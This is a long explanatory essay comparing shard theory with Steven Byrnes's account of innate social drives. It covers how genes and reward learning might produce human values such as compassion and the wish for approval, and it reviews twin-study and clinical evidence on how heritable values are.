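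An older explanation for such behaviour is steep discounting, in which people give far too much weight to rewards that are about to arrive. An evening drink looks unwise in the morning but irresistible at the bar because it is then only seconds away. Researchers could compare the explanations by keeping the delay constant and changing only the cues, for instance by offering a drink in five minutes with the bottle either on the table or in a cupboard. Steep discounting alone predicts no difference, whereas shard theory predicts that more people will accept when they can see the bottle. Even that result would not show where values come from, since a conditioned craving could exist alongside values with a different origin.

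### Which rewards the genome supplies

The theory includes sugar and smiles as rewards, but it lacks a full list and an explanation of how an innate circuit recognises a smile. This gap is serious because the choice of rewards probably matters a great deal. A dog raised in a family shares many of the children's experiences and has most of the same brain parts, but comes to care about rather different things.

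The gap also makes it hard to explain why people's values are so similar. Some accounts of shard theory hold that values depend heavily on the order of a person's experiences, in which case different childhoods should produce adults with very different values. Pope answers that values are surprisingly easy to learn. People born blind have much the same morals as everyone else, and so do people who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since soon after birth, even though evolution can hardly have prepared the brain for either condition.

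These cases are good evidence that human values do not depend on one exact set of inputs or connections, but they don't show that there are few innate rewards. A blind baby never sees a smile, so something else, such as a voice or a touch, has to make company rewarding. If values develop normally when one source of reward is missing, the genome probably supplies several.

In the interview, Pope also accepted that the genome could specify more than crude rewards. Pope agreed with Byrnes's explanation of the rats that suddenly wanted salt, in which an innate circuit acts through a learned prediction of the taste, and thought innate circuits might detect emotions in a similar way. For instance, a circuit could detect whatever in the brain tends to accompany both hunger and pain, which would mostly be anger. Another circuit might detect awe, and people whose brains reward awe more strongly might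 be more drawn to religion.

When Filan asked how genes could influence something as complicated as religious behaviour, Pope gave the example of awe. This example makes shard theory more plausible but less distinctive. A genome that builds detectors for anger and awe supplies much more than a few crude rewards, which makes Pope's position hard to distinguish from Byrnes's.

### Learning from thought and from other people

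Psychologists recognise many kinds of learning, and reward accounts for only some of them. *shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) argues that the theory neglects top-down influences, such as conscious plans and what people learn by instruction or imitation. Reward does affect what people notice. In a 2016 study by Brian Anderson and colleagues, people searched for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. The colours that had paid kept attracting attention, especially in people who released more dopamine. But a student can also decide to ignore a distraction and listen to a lecture. One participant in the essay's discussion accepted the theory for very basic learning systems but thought it a stretch to treat all human thinking as a contest between shards.

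Pope replies that the context for a shard can be a thought. For example, someone who notices a rude thought might have learned to replace it with a kinder one, without doing anything another person could see or reward. Conscious plans would then be made of shards too. This removes the contradiction but makes the theory harder to test, because almost any influence on a decision could count as a shard.

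Pope suggested that philosophical reflection rarely affects what people want to eat. Filan, who is vegan, replied that it does whenever there is meat on the menu. Pope thought this was unusual, and suggested that people learn a preference for consistency in their moral beliefs. Shard theory would still have to explain what rewarded consistency in the first place.

Another problem, which Udell admits, is that people get better at credit assignment as they grow older. An adult may realise years later that a joke hurt a friend, and stop telling jokes like it, even though nobody complained. A rule that assigns credit only to the previous 30 seconds cannot explain this. Perhaps remembering the joke makes it active again, and the shame that follows acts as a punishment. But then something has to trigger shame at the thought of the friend's hurt, which raises the symbol grounding problem again.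 Udell suggests that people learn to control which thoughts they dwell on, but acknowledges that this leaves much unexplained.

### "Values" or "desires"

Byrnes has complained repeatedly that Turner and Pope write "values" where he would write "desires". He likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and thousands of other things, and there clearly isn't a separate gene for each. Genes that affect taste probably contribute to his liking for chocolate, and a first kiss beside the river would have made him like it a little more. If "values" means likes of this kind, almost everybody already agrees that people learn them. Byrnes also objects to "crude", because he thinks the innate reward circuitry is intricate, though far simpler than an adult's desires.

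The complaint is fair, because a shard for juice and a lasting concern for a sister are both learned influences on decisions, but only the second is a value in the ordinary sense. Pope suggests separating them by whether people endorse the influence and whether others encourage it. A programmer might happily take a pill that changed which programming language they were best at, but few people would take one that made them less kind. This test helps identify which of a person's desires are values, but it doesn't explain how kindness became one of them.

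Turner replied by dropping the word and asking how the genome, in a given culture, reliably produces influences that lead people to help their family and friends. That question is clear, but shard theory has answered only part of it. The theory describes how a reward could cause a child to become attached to a particular friend, but it doesn't identify which innate rewards make such attachments so reliable.

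### What has happened since 2022

Turner stopped developing the theory at the end of 2022 and moved to experiments on artificial networks. In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They expected the network to have several goals that depended on the situation, and found some. When they subtracted the part of its internal activity associated with the cheese, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the right side of the maze. In other tests, they could often send the mouse to a place they had chosen by changing a single number inside the network.

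In October 2024 Turner still thought the theory was broadly correct, but wished it had been called the "shard frame" because the word "theory" had confused people. The theory still had no precise definition of a shard. In 2025 Turner accepted that one argument about reward had left out the fact that a language model reads a great deal about rewards before its reward training begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present early enough for that training to reinforce them. The same could be true of an adult who knows about dopamine, though hardly of a baby.

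In a 2026 talk, the philosopher de Font Reaulx asked what, if anything, in people corresponds to the reward in theories of learning. The reward should be simple enough for an innate signal to provide, but it should also be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. These requirements tend to conflict, and shard theory keeps only the first.

None of this later work measured human brains. The closest animal match is probably the lamprey, an ancient kind of fish. Different regions of its forebrain each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and the striatum lets the strongest bid control the muscles. This closely resembles shards bidding for plans. But these behaviours are standard for the species, so the lamprey shows how a brain could choose between competing influences without showing that it learned them from reward.

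## Byrnes's account: innate signals that train detectors

Shard theory doesn't explain how an innate circuit recognises a smile, or why people go on caring about a friend who has stopped smiling at them. Byrnes has worked on the origin of social motives since 2019, and taught himself neuroscience largely for that purpose. In his account, the genome supplies crude detectors that train other detectors during a person's life, and the trained ones can respond to a thought alone.

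### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into areas that learn from scratch and areas that don't. The areas that learn from scratch form the Learning Subsystem, which builds the world model, makes plans and predicts their results. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, form the Steering Subsystem. It contains the fixed routines a species needs, such as the muscle contractions for vomiting, and sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other teaching signals. Squirrel and human cortices are built in much the same way, but different signals train them, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another.

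Byrnes's account would explain why mammals process vision twice, in the visual cortex and in the superior colliculus. The wiring of the superior colliculus doesn't depend on learning, so development can connect it to a mouse's escape circuit before birth.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls this background and the first steps of the mechanism below "rock-solid in my mind". The experiments on hunger, attack and parenting in mice support his view of the hypothalamus. His view of the cortex is less secure, since researchers have not settled how much of the cortex learns from scratch.

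### The wish to be liked

Byrnes's main example of a social instinct is the wish to be liked and admired, especially by people who seem important. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives several reasons to think this wish is innate. People help those they admire, so the wish would have been useful to our ancestors. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. Adults also want it for more than its practical benefits. Byrnes, for example, would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career.

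He also believes that the wish exists in every culture but varies a lot in strength, and that some psychopaths hardly have it. He thinks this pattern fits an innate drive better than a learned strategy, because innate drives can vary between people, as sensitivity to pain does, while practically everyone learns a strategy like scratching an itch with their fingernails.

None of this excludes learning. A small child gets food, comfort and games from people who are pleased with her, so she could learn early to want their approval and keep wanting it when it brings nothing else. People also vary greatly in tastes they have plainly learned. The earlier reasons make an innate contribution plausible, but they don't show that the wish for approval has its own circuit, and Byrnes no longer thinks it does.

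### How a crude cue trains a detector

Byrnes calls a trained detector a "short-term predictor" or a "Thought Assessor". It has inputs from the world model, a teaching signal from the Steering Subsystem, and an output line that runs back there. Fear of spiders shows how it works:

1. An innate circuit detects a crude cue, such as something small that skitters, and makes the heart race.
2. The same circuit sends the detector a teaching signal. If the detector's output was too low, its connections from whatever the person was thinking about grow stronger. If the output was too high, they weaken.
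3. Later, the thought of a spider makes the detector fire. Its output reaches the innate circuit and can make the heart race with no spider in view.

Byrnes calls the third step "defer-to-predictor mode" because the innate circuit reacts to a prediction as if it were the real thing. The genome only has to specify two connections, one for the teaching signal and one for the output, and doesn't have to locate the concept of a spider. Both connections run between places that development can locate.

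The innate part stays crude throughout life. A centipede may trigger it, and an oddly shaped spider sitting still may not, no matter how much the person knows about spiders.

Byrnes is confident about these steps but much less so about where they happen. He thinks most of the detectors are small clusters of cells in the amygdala, in part of the nucleus accumbens, and in the lateral septum, a nearby forebrain region. The teaching signal may arrive as dopamine.

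### A spider and a daydream

A detector that learns from whatever is on a person's mind could easily learn the wrong thing. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes someone who is daydreaming about the singer Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. Without some safeguard, they would become afraid of Taylor Swift.

Byrnes proposed two safeguards. First, the innate circuit forces the person's attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream. Second, the detector learns only while the person is attending to what they see, so it learns nothing from daydreams or memories.

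A simple rule shows the effect. Each thought has a strength, which starts at zero, and an activity between 0 and 1. The detector's output is the sum of strength times activity over all the active thoughts, and learning changes each strength as follows:

change in strength = learning rate × (teaching signal − output) × activity

Suppose the girl is in the cellar, the innate circuit sends a signal of 1 when it detects a spider, and the learning rate is 0.4 when learning is on.

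| Moment | On her mind (activity) | Teaching signal | Learning rate | Strength of "spider" afterwards | Strength of "Taylor Swift" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider appears | Taylor Swift (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her attention jumps to it | Spider (1), cellar (0.3) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| In bed, she imagines a spider | Spider (1) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

If learning had been on at the first moment, "Taylor Swift" would have gained a strength of 0.40. At the third moment, in bed, the output is 0.40 but there is no spider, so with learning on, the strength of "spider" would fall to 0.24. A few more such thoughts would wipe out most of the fear. With learning off, the girl can imagine spiders without losing her fear of them. After two more encounters with spiders in the cellar, "spider" would have a strength of about 0.75 and "cellar" about 0.23.

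A reader objected that this is not selective enough. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a dark cellar, the person will be looking at the bike too, but nobody becomes afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that the person learns something about the bike, but thought the effect would usually be too weak to notice. Under the rule above, a bike with an activity of 0.3 when the spider lands gains a strength of only 0.12. The bike and the cellar together would produce 0.24, so the person might feel uneasy on returning to the cellar, but a different bike in a bright gym would have little effect. Seeing several bikes without spiders would then remove the remaining effect.

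Byrnes withdrew the daydream example in May 2026, calling it poorly described and partly incorrect. He still thinks the brain has this problem and solves it this way, partly through a brief pause in the firing of certain cells in the striatum when something grabs an animal's attention.

### Imprinting and the fear of strangers

Imprinting is the simplest social case. In Byrnes's model, a gosling has a detector for "mother", with inputs from the visual areas of its forebrain. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude circuit in its midbrain sends a teaching signal whenever something roughly mother-like is in view, and the detector learns what that thing looks like. The teaching then stops for good, and the detector's output rewards the gosling for being near whatever the detector learned to recognize, and for plans to get near it.

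Byrnes offers this as practice in thinking about such circuits and admits that he hasn't read the imprinting research deeply. A permanent stop to learning is too strict, at least for chicks, because later exposure to a different object can weaken their first preference.

A reader raised the more general problem that a detector would gradually become less accurate if it stopped learning, because a loved one's appearance changes, and so does the way a growing brain represents it. Byrnes suggested that a detector could keep training itself whenever its confidence exceeded 95%, though he worried that it might drift until it responded to noise. Alternatively, another mechanism might take over. Geese may not need a solution, because an adult goose's appearance changes little, but the girl does, because her sister looks very different at ten than she did as a newborn.

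Byrnes's second sketch is about young children who fear strangers. An innate circuit produces fear by default when it detects that an adult is close. But the circuit also receives signals from detectors for safety and comfort, and a strong enough signal cancels the fear. On a stranger's first visit, the detectors have learned nothing about the stranger, so the child is frightened. If the stranger stays and plays, the fear fades, and the detectors learn to predict calm. By a later visit, the child is relaxed from the start. Byrnes doesn't insist that this happens in people, but the sketch illustrates how an innate circuit can combine a crude cue with a learned prediction.

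### Reading another person's feelings

Spiders and mothers have a characteristic look, but the unhappiness of a sister in another room does not, so Byrnes needs to explain how an innate circuit can respond to what someone else feels.

Byrnes starts with two thoughts that share some concepts. "My stomach is being punched" makes a person cringe, so "his stomach is being punched" should also cause a slight cringe. Beren Millidge, who has also tried to link neuroscience to AI alignment, argued in 2023 that empathy follows naturally from this kind of overlap and did not have to evolve separately for its social benefits. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), arguing that people can easily have different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta, so the brain should learn to tell the two punches apart.

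Suppose the second thought at first produces a cringe of 0.3. Each time the girl sees somebody else get hurt, her own stomach is fine, so the detector has overestimated. If each occasion removes 40% of the error, the cringe falls to about 0.02 after five, so empathy that relied on the overlap alone would not last long.

Byrnes's solution is again to control attention and learning. It needs an innate signal for the presence of another person, which he called the "thinking of a conspecific" flag until April 2026 and now calls the "social attention reflex". A face, a voice, a walk or a touch can set it off, and after training, so can the thought of somebody. The reflex briefly turns attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. When the girl's sister smiles at her, the process would go like this:

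1. The girl has already formed a concept of pleasure from her own feelings, and has learned that pleasure goes with smiling.
2. While she was attending to those feelings, a detector learned that this concept accompanies her innate pleasure signal.
3. Her sister's smile sets off the reflex, so for a fraction of a second, the concept of pleasure no longer has to match what the girl herself feels. Her idea of a smile activates it instead.
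4. The detector fires, but because her attention is not on her own body, it learns nothing and so can't unlearn the link.

The Steering Subsystem now receives two signals together, one for another person and one for pleasure. An innate circuit that responds only to the combination would in effect respond to somebody else's pleasure. Byrnes calls the brief signal a "transient empathetic simulation". It is faster than ordinary empathy and could lead to gloating as well as kindness.

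The May 2026 version calls the detector in the second step an "interoceptive concept finder". This detector comes close to what Turner thought the genome could not provide. It needs no information about where a learned concept is located, because it finds the concept that is active whenever a particular innate signal is. This works for the girl's own feelings because her hypothalamus and brainstem register them directly, and the same concept then applies to other people's feelings. If the theory is right, someone who had never felt pain should lack this means of detecting other people's pain, so people born without pain provide a natural test.

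In this version, a smile doesn't have to be innately rewarding. One reader suggested that innate circuits might detect facial expressions directly, including microexpressions, which last a fraction of a second. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He added that people quickly become aware of whatever triggers their innate reactions, such as a ball flying at their face, yet most people never notice microexpressions.

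Byrnes says he feels "pretty good" about this part of the theory, but his reasons are indirect. He finds that he feels proudest exactly when he imagines a friend being impressed. He also can't think of another way to build most social instincts, though the strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly he looked for alternatives. He cites no experiment in which the sight of another person briefly drew someone's attention away from their own body.

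The reader who brought up microexpressions also objected that, if the theory were right, people could make themselves happy just by telling themselves that others are happy. Byrnes answered that people cannot believe whatever they like. Someone at a desk in Boston, for example, cannot believe they are diving off Madagascar. But he would not explain why wishing that Sally were happy doesn't activate the same concepts as believing it, because he doesn't want to discuss the brain algorithms involved in public, so outsiders cannot assess that part of his answer.

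### Compassion and spite

Knowing what another person feels is not the same as caring about it. Byrnes therefore adds a quantity that he calls the "friend (+) vs enemy (−)" parameter. If it is positive, the other person's pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad. If it is negative, the effects are reversed. A second quantity, a momentary rise in physiological arousal, tracks how much seems to be at stake with this person. A rough version of the circuit would be:

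reward = friendliness × stakes × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose the girl's sister grazes her knee, and the sister's apparent pleasure is −0.6. With a friendliness of 1 and stakes of 0.5, the girl receives a reward of −0.3, which is a punishment, so she has a reason to help. If the injured person is instead a rival with a friendliness of −1 and the other values stay the same, the girl receives +0.3, so the same circuit would produce compassion or spite depending on the sign of the friendliness value.

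Byrnes describes this as much more speculative than the earlier steps and "oversimplified at best". He suspects that friend and enemy correspond to two groups of cells in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. As far as he knows, nobody has found the friend and enemy cells. Rats free trapped companions, but this isn't conclusive evidence because, as he points out, a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He knows of no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm a rat they dislike, apart from fixed threats and attacks.

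Much of the original puzzle now depends on how somebody becomes a friend. Byrnes suggests that the parameter rises when thoughts of a person coincide with good things, including non-social ones like food, and that many other innate circuits affect it. Some of those circuits could respond to the kinship cues that Lieberman and colleagues studied.

Some evidence supports the part of Byrnes's account about good things. Psychologists at the University of Southern California linked one person's joy to participants' own rewards. The participants came to care more about that person, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. Shard theory also predicts such a bond. Its persistence fits Byrnes's account slightly better, though habits also take time to fade.

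### How sympathy lasts

In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes divided the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, according to whether the other person counts as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
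| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward is closest to what the girl feels for her sister. It also addresses the problem that shard theory could not solve. In both theories, a desire fades if reward stops following it, but in Byrnes's account, the trained detectors come before the reward and help to produce it. The thought that her sister is unhappy keeps causing a real punishment, even when the sister is too far away for the girl to see her smile or hear her cry. Rewards therefore continue to sustain the girl's desire to help.

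This makes the sister's happiness an end for the girl, at least in the sense that she wants it without expecting anything further from it. But she could also escape the punishment by not thinking about her sister. Byrnes accepts that this happens, as when people burn out in jobs with traumatised clients. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not really suffering, or hardly a person. He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people like to see themselves as compassionate, that anxiety holds their attention on the problem, and that love and a general interest in other people contribute. These additions may well be right, but they mean that the circuit alone doesn't explain why people stay with a friend who is suffering.

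### The wish to be admired

Byrnes originally thought that the wish to be admired needed its own innate drive. He now thinks the same circuit produces it, because the social attention reflex is especially active when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey". At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. Suppose the girl's circuit fires 100 times in a week, and her sister is looking at her 80 of those times. Most of the rewards will then follow thoughts such as "she's pleased with me", and the girl will come to want her sister to be pleased with her.

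People could differ in how much they care about admiration relative to others' happiness. Someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact would care more about admiration. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, because they react strongly to people around them but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. He calls this an attempted explanation. He also guesses that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked.

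Byrnes used to think that people want admiration most from those they admire. He now thinks they want it most from anyone with whom a lot seems to be at stake, such as a boss they only mildly like. For example, his nine-year-old son longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to his earlier essay *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it is still worth reading.

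*Social drives 2* (2025) traces much of social life, including pride, blame-avoidance and obedience to norms, to Approval Reward. Since a thought can trigger the reward, imagining a friend's approval should give a faint version of the pleasure of receiving it. Byrnes suspects that most people do this constantly, and wouldn't be surprised if they did it 10,000 times a day. After somebody important praises one of his essays, he feels an urge to reread it, and he thinks that when he does, he is enjoying each paragraph through that person's eyes.

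The same mechanism could explain why people follow norms when nobody will find out. A person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious even though they know it can't escape. Likewise, someone who is sure they won't be caught may still feel a little dread of being found out.

Punishing others for breaking norms is harder to explain. A reader pointed out that punishing a liar earns approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. If approval were the only motive, nobody would start punishing liars. Byrnes proposed that punishment starts with ordinary conflicts. If two sisters want different dinners and their parents will buy only one, each is in the other's way and may come to see her as an enemy. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about what they dislike, so anger at a liar can then show that someone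 values honesty. The reader found this plausible but asked how the friend-or-enemy parameter changes, which Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail.

### Feelings but not thoughts

The theory makes the unusual prediction that social instincts respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. The girl can imagine that her sister is looking at a saxophone, but this can't trigger anything in her hypothalamus, which has innate signals for pain, pleasure and arousal but not for saxophones. Byrnes thinks the prediction matches everyday experience.

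One apparent exception is that most people would hate it if a friend believed they had stolen something, and a belief is a thought. Byrnes could answer that they hate how the friend must feel about them. A better test would be whether people were just as upset if the friend believed it but felt as warmly towards them as before. If they were, that would count against the prediction, although the word "directly" leaves some room for an indirect route through other feelings.

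Byrnes has proposed a more decisive experiment on the brain. Researchers would find one of the innate circuits that detect other members of the species, such as a face detector in the brainstem, trace where its outputs go, and study each destination as a possible source of the social attention reflex. If he had to guess, he would look in the medial preoptic area, which contains the circuits for parenting and social contact in mice. He also expects that researchers could produce a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain within years rather than decades, which would make such searches much easier.

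Byrnes is far less hopeful about psychological experiments. In the discussion of *Social drives 1*, a commenter listed feelings that don't seem to fit the four kinds of reward, such as envy of a friend, admiration for a rival, pity for a wounded enemy, and private guilt. Byrnes had an answer for each. For instance, he suggested that envy may be the frustration of being reminded of something you want and can't have, rather than a social instinct. He also said that the same person can seem like a friend one second and an enemy the next, depending on which of their qualities you are thinking about.

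The commenter replied that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" as he went, and suggested measuring people's facial muscles while prompts drew attention to a rival's good and bad points in turn. Byrnes acknowledged the danger of inventing explanations after the fact, and said that some of his answers were early brainstorming. But he doubted that such experiments were worth doing, because he could easily explain either result. He probably could, and that is a weakness of the theory. If friendliness can change sign within a second or two, the circuit is compatible with almost any mixture of feelings, so everyday examples of such feelings are also weak evidence for the theory.

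### Marblestone's case for the theory

The theory's most prominent advocate is Adam Marblestone, who had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. In an essay for Asterisk, he gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of a scientist or of professional respect, so he thinks trained detectors connect the situation to the shame. He thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these detectors, for responses ranging from goosebumps to crying.

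Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit triggers laughter when an animal senses mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or a play fight. Researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats. A trained detector could extend the reaction from tickling and peekaboo to jokes.

Marblestone also uses examples from other animals. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises until its song matches. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it, but these error signals fade when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body.

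The songbird is the more valuable example because it shows that a brain can calculate a reward from something it has learned and adjust the calculation to the social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires. The fly shows that even a small brain can have many separate teaching signals. Neither is evidence for a compassion circuit or for any particular human detector. Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and thinks that testing it without a better map of the brain would be a somewhat unguided search.

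### How people absorb culture

Byrnes's critics also dispute how much of morality comes from innate drives. One argued that people learn most of it from the culture around them, simply because their brains learn to predict the world, and that language models acquire moral intuitions from human writing in a similar way. Byrnes agrees about language models, which learn by imitating text, but he thinks people absorb a culture's values only if their innate drives make them want to.

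Byrnes's evidence is that people are selective about whose norms they adopt. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds, whom they find impressive, and ignore or deliberately break the norms of forty-year-olds, though they may well spend more time with their parents and teachers. They would learn both sets of norms equally well from prediction alone. In Byrnes's account, Approval Reward leads them to adopt the norms of people whose approval they want.

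The example shows only that something beyond prediction selects which norms people adopt. This could be an innate circuit for approval, or people could have learned whom to copy because older teenagers controlled access to parties and friends. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by studying children too young to have had much to gain from the people they admire. If a toddler copies the preferences of an impressive stranger over those of the adult who feeds her, that would be hard to explain with crude rewards.

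## Evidence from people: twins, rare conditions and infants

In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued that twin studies had already contradicted shard theory. He read the theory as a mild version of the blank slate, with the genome supplying a few rewards such as sweetness and experience supplying nearly everything else. He reasoned that, if so, genes should matter most at birth and less as experience accumulates, and differences in people's values should come mainly from their families and cultures.

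Behaviour geneticists, who study how genetic differences relate to differences in behaviour, have mostly found the opposite. Miller cited a 2015 analysis that combined studies of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 49%, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the differences between people. Growing up in the same home usually had little effect. Heritability also tends to increase with age. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and the heritability of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven.

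### Measuring heritability with twins

Identical twins share practically all their genetic variants. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the variants that differ between people. If genes affect a trait, identical twins should therefore resemble each other more, and the simplest estimates come from two correlations:

heritability = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

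effect of a shared home = 2 × fraternal twins' correlation − identical twins' correlation

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports that cooperativeness scores had a correlation of 0.59 in 423 identical pairs and 0.40 in 408 fraternal pairs. The estimated heritability is twice the difference between these correlations, or 0.38. The rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.21, is the effect of a shared home. The remaining 0.41 of the variation covers experiences that only one twin had and measurement error. Even with more than 800 pairs, the heritability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.57.

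Most twin research on values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges abstract goals in a circle. Concern for others lies opposite personal success and power, and openness to change lies opposite tradition and security. Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of these values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). In most of the studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values, and the statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The shared home generally mattered less, while experiences that twins did not share contributed to every value.

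Knafo and Spinath's *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* studied the values of 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam's *Values in Middle Childhood* studied those of 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. Among young adults, *The winding roads to adulthood* (2021) found an average heritability of 34% across a range of traits and outcomes. The figure for environmental concern was 53%, although evolution is very unlikely to have prepared people to hold opinions about recycling.

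The method has well-known weaknesses. Parents and teachers may treat identical twins more alike, which would inflate the estimates. Couples often share political and religious attitudes, which makes their fraternal twins genetically more similar than the formula assumes and so lowers the estimates. The formula can also give impossible results. In the Swedish study, identical twins' scores for persistence correlated at 0.56 and fraternal twins' at only 0.11, which would make the heritability 0.90. Genes cannot account for 90% of the differences if people with the same genes correlate at only 0.56. A fuller model in the same study gave 0.52. The fraternal correlation may be so low because genes act in combination, or because families exaggerate the contrast between fraternal twins.

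Geneticists can avoid some of these problems by reading people's DNA directly. They predict a trait by adding up the tiny effects of many variants into a polygenic score. These scores usually explain much less of the variation in a trait than twin studies suggest they should. They can also reflect the influence of ancestry, or of the home that parents with certain genes provide.

*The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) compared a score for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, with the whole circle of values. The relationship changed smoothly around the circle, from positive on one side to negative on the other. This is roughly what one would expect if a few general sensitivities, for instance to threat, influenced many values at once. However, Schwartz's method measures each value relative to a person's other values,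 so a rise on one side of the circle tends to mean a fall on the other, regardless of genetic effects.

### How a few rewards could make values heritable

Pope was surprised that Miller took shard theory for a blank-slate theory, and said he would have guessed that genes explain about half of the differences between people in a typical trait, including values. The theory was about how genes influence values, not how much. Byrnes, who finds twin studies compelling, proposed that people inherit different strengths of the same innate rewards, which lead them to different values.

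For example, suppose people come to value helping at a food bank because others smile at them there, and the strength of that value equals the reward from each smile times the number of smiles. Half the population inherits a reward of 0.8 per smile, and the other half inherits a reward of 1.2. Independently of that, half grow up with 80 smiles and half with 120.

| Inherited reward per smile | Value after 80 smiles | Value after 120 smiles |
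|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64 | 96 |
| 1.2 | 96 | 144 |

The average is 100 and the variance, the usual measure of how much people differ, is 816. The inherited difference accounts for 400 of this, so the heritability is 49%, even though no gene here has anything to do with food banks.

Suppose the people grow up and choose how to spend their time. Those who enjoy smiles more seek them out more often and collect 120, while the others collect 80. Only the values 64 and 144 remain, and which one a person has depends entirely on their genes. Heritability has risen to 100% because experience accumulated. Byrnes gave a similar explanation for why heritability rises with age. A child with an innate leaning towards authoritarian ideas may never hear any at home, but by adulthood she will probably have come across some and found them appealing. He added that he doesn't know what innate reward would produce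 that leaning.

If everybody inherited a reward of 1, heritability would be zero, even though nobody would value the food bank without that reward. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out in 1995 that the number of fingers on a hand has very low heritability for this reason. Genes give nearly everyone five, and accidents cause most of the exceptions. Wearing earrings, by contrast, was highly heritable in America when only women did it, because the difference between men and women is genetic.

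Heritability therefore cannot show which of the three candidate answers is right. The same correlations between twins could come from genetic variation in any of a concept-scanning circuit, the cue that trains a detector, or the strength of a crude reward. Miller's evidence refutes the idea that upbringing alone explains why people's values differ, but Turner and Pope did not hold that view.

Twin studies might still help if researchers compared many values at once. The genetic influences on hundreds of specific values should overlap heavily if a few reward strengths shape them all, whereas many of those influences should vary independently if each value has its own circuit.

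Miller also objected to the claim that the genome cannot find learned concepts. He argued that the same reasoning would imply that genes cannot build a spine or a retina, since nothing scans a finished retina and writes it back into the DNA. One commenter replied that this confused evolution with development. Evolution can favour people who avoid dying, but that does not explain what the favoured genes do in a growing brain.

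Miller thought the details hardly mattered, because animals reliably keep track of predators, mates and offspring. Turner answered that successes are easier to notice than failures. He imagined a frog that understands that a certain undercurrent is deadly, though it can't see or feel anything that marks the place. Evolution might be unable to make frogs fear that undercurrent, and biologists would never notice the missing fear. Turner's answer is persuasive because most of the dangers and opportunities Miller listed have a characteristic look, sound or smell, so they give little evidence about things that have none.

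### Genetic males raised as girls

Rare conditions can be more informative than twins because they change one part of the process and leave others unchanged. They might reveal an innate target (a kind of thing the genome makes people care about in itself), an innate cue, or only the strength of a reward.

Cloacal exstrophy is a severe birth defect of the pelvis that leaves boys without a normal penis. Doctors used to advise parents to raise these boys as girls, and surgeons gave them female genitals. *Psychosexual development in genetic males assigned female* (2004) describes studies of 29 children with the condition. Before birth they had been exposed to typical male levels of androgens, hormones such as testosterone, but those raised as girls did not have the usual surges in infancy and at puberty. All of them still developed in a markedly male-typical way.

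A few other boys were raised as girls because an accident in infancy had destroyed the penis. The best known is David Reimer, a Canadian who rejected life as a girl in his teens and later married a woman. Another Canadian continued to live as a woman and was bisexual, though attracted mainly to women. That case suggests that attraction does not depend only on which sex a person feels they are.

*Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science* (Bailey et al., 2016) reports on seven people of both kinds whose adult attractions were known. All seven were attracted mainly or only to women. If attraction came from the social rewards that girls receive for taking an interest in boys, most of the seven should have been attracted to men, as most women are. The sample is small, and the parents knew their children's history and may have treated them differently from other girls. But if upbringing were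 the main influence, it would be very unlikely to fail in all seven cases.

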